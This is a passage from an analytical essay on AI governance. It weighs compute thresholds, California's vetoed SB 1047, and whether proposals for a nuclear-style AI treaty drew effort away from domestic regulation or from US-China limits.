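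Regulators use the legal compute thresholds to decide which companies must meet extra requirements, and a company that crosses one has done nothing wrong. Inspectors use the IAEA's significant quantity for a different purpose, to judge how much missing material should alarm them. The EU already had a rule similar to the compute thresholds in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess "systemic risks". The AI Act uses the same phrase and a similar method, so internet regulation is a more likely model for it than nuclear safeguards.

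California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had similarly argued that summer, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. The many Claude models of 2026 that fell below 10^26 operations support both criticisms, which apply to compute thresholds in treaties as well as in laws.

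### Did treaty plans draw effort away from regulation?

Kahn and Horowitz made this accusation most directly in AI Frontiers, writing that time and energy spent on an "IAEA for AI" is "not invested in more practical and promising solutions." They gave no figures. The claim is obviously true of any one person's working day, but whether it is true of AI governance as a whole depends on whether the people and money would otherwise have gone to domestic regulation, and whether that regulation suffered.

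Three kinds of evidence could show this:

- **Funding.** Grant records might show that money for work on treaties rose while money for work on domestic rules fell, or that a funder turned down one to pay for the other.
- **Staff.** Employment records might show specialists leaving regulators, standards bodies or consumer protection for treaty projects, with nobody to replace them.
- **Legislative time.** Lawmakers might have dropped a bill or cancelled hearings because they expected an international agreement to solve the problem.

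Nobody appears to have published a study of any of these. What evidence exists is indirect, and most of it counts against the accusation.

The literature on nuclear lessons is small. Hatz found 43 works from about a decade, or roughly four a year. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 American states adopted in 2025. These numbers are not strictly comparable, since a good paper can take much longer to produce than a trivial measure. But they make it hard to believe that treaty plans used up most of the available effort.

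Some people worked on both domestic law and proposals that drew on nuclear history. O'Keefe helped write one of the main proposals for regulating frontier developers before he proposed Chips for Peace. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 in the year before he and his co-authors published MAIM. They clearly did not abandon domestic law, though they might have done more for it if they had spent no time on nuclear history.

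Politicians who blocked or delayed domestic rules gave other reasons. Newsom criticized the design of SB 1047. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of these federal measures mainly argued that conflicting state rules would burden companies and help China. If nuclear-age thinking has harmed domestic regulation, the idea of an arms race is more likely to be responsible than the idea of a treaty. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." Even that link is uncertain, because rivalry with China would be a convenient argument against regulation even if nuclear weapons had never existed.

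*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested a related worry, that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. It reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Unlike survey respondents, legislators with limited time may have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and addressing present harms.

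The alternatives that Kahn and Horowitz recommend include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. All but the Food and Drug Administration rest on treaties between states. Their objection is therefore to nuclear models specifically, and a researcher could meet it by replacing the IAEA with civil aviation as a model, without doing anything for domestic law.

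### Have governments neglected limits on each other?

Of the eight instruments in the first table, five deal mainly with companies. The other three are agreements between governments, but none of them limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe convention concerns rights, the Geneva decision concerns weapons, and the US-China channel is for exchanging messages. If treaty advocates did take a large share of the field's attention, they have achieved very little with it.

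Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis comes. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit with programmes on nuclear risk. A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His treasury secretary kept preparing the dialogue, so American policy was less settled than either event suggests.

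A lack of agreements does not prove neglect, since governments may have considered limits and decided that they could not verify them or did not want them. Evidence of neglect would be a workable offer that one side ignored, or a failure to fund research on verification that both sides said they needed. The September talks come closest to an ignored offer. Access to advanced chips is among the most valuable things Washington could offer Beijing, and the American side excluded it from the talks. That may have been sensible if the aim was to preserve an American lead, but it left little to trade for a limit on what either country builds.
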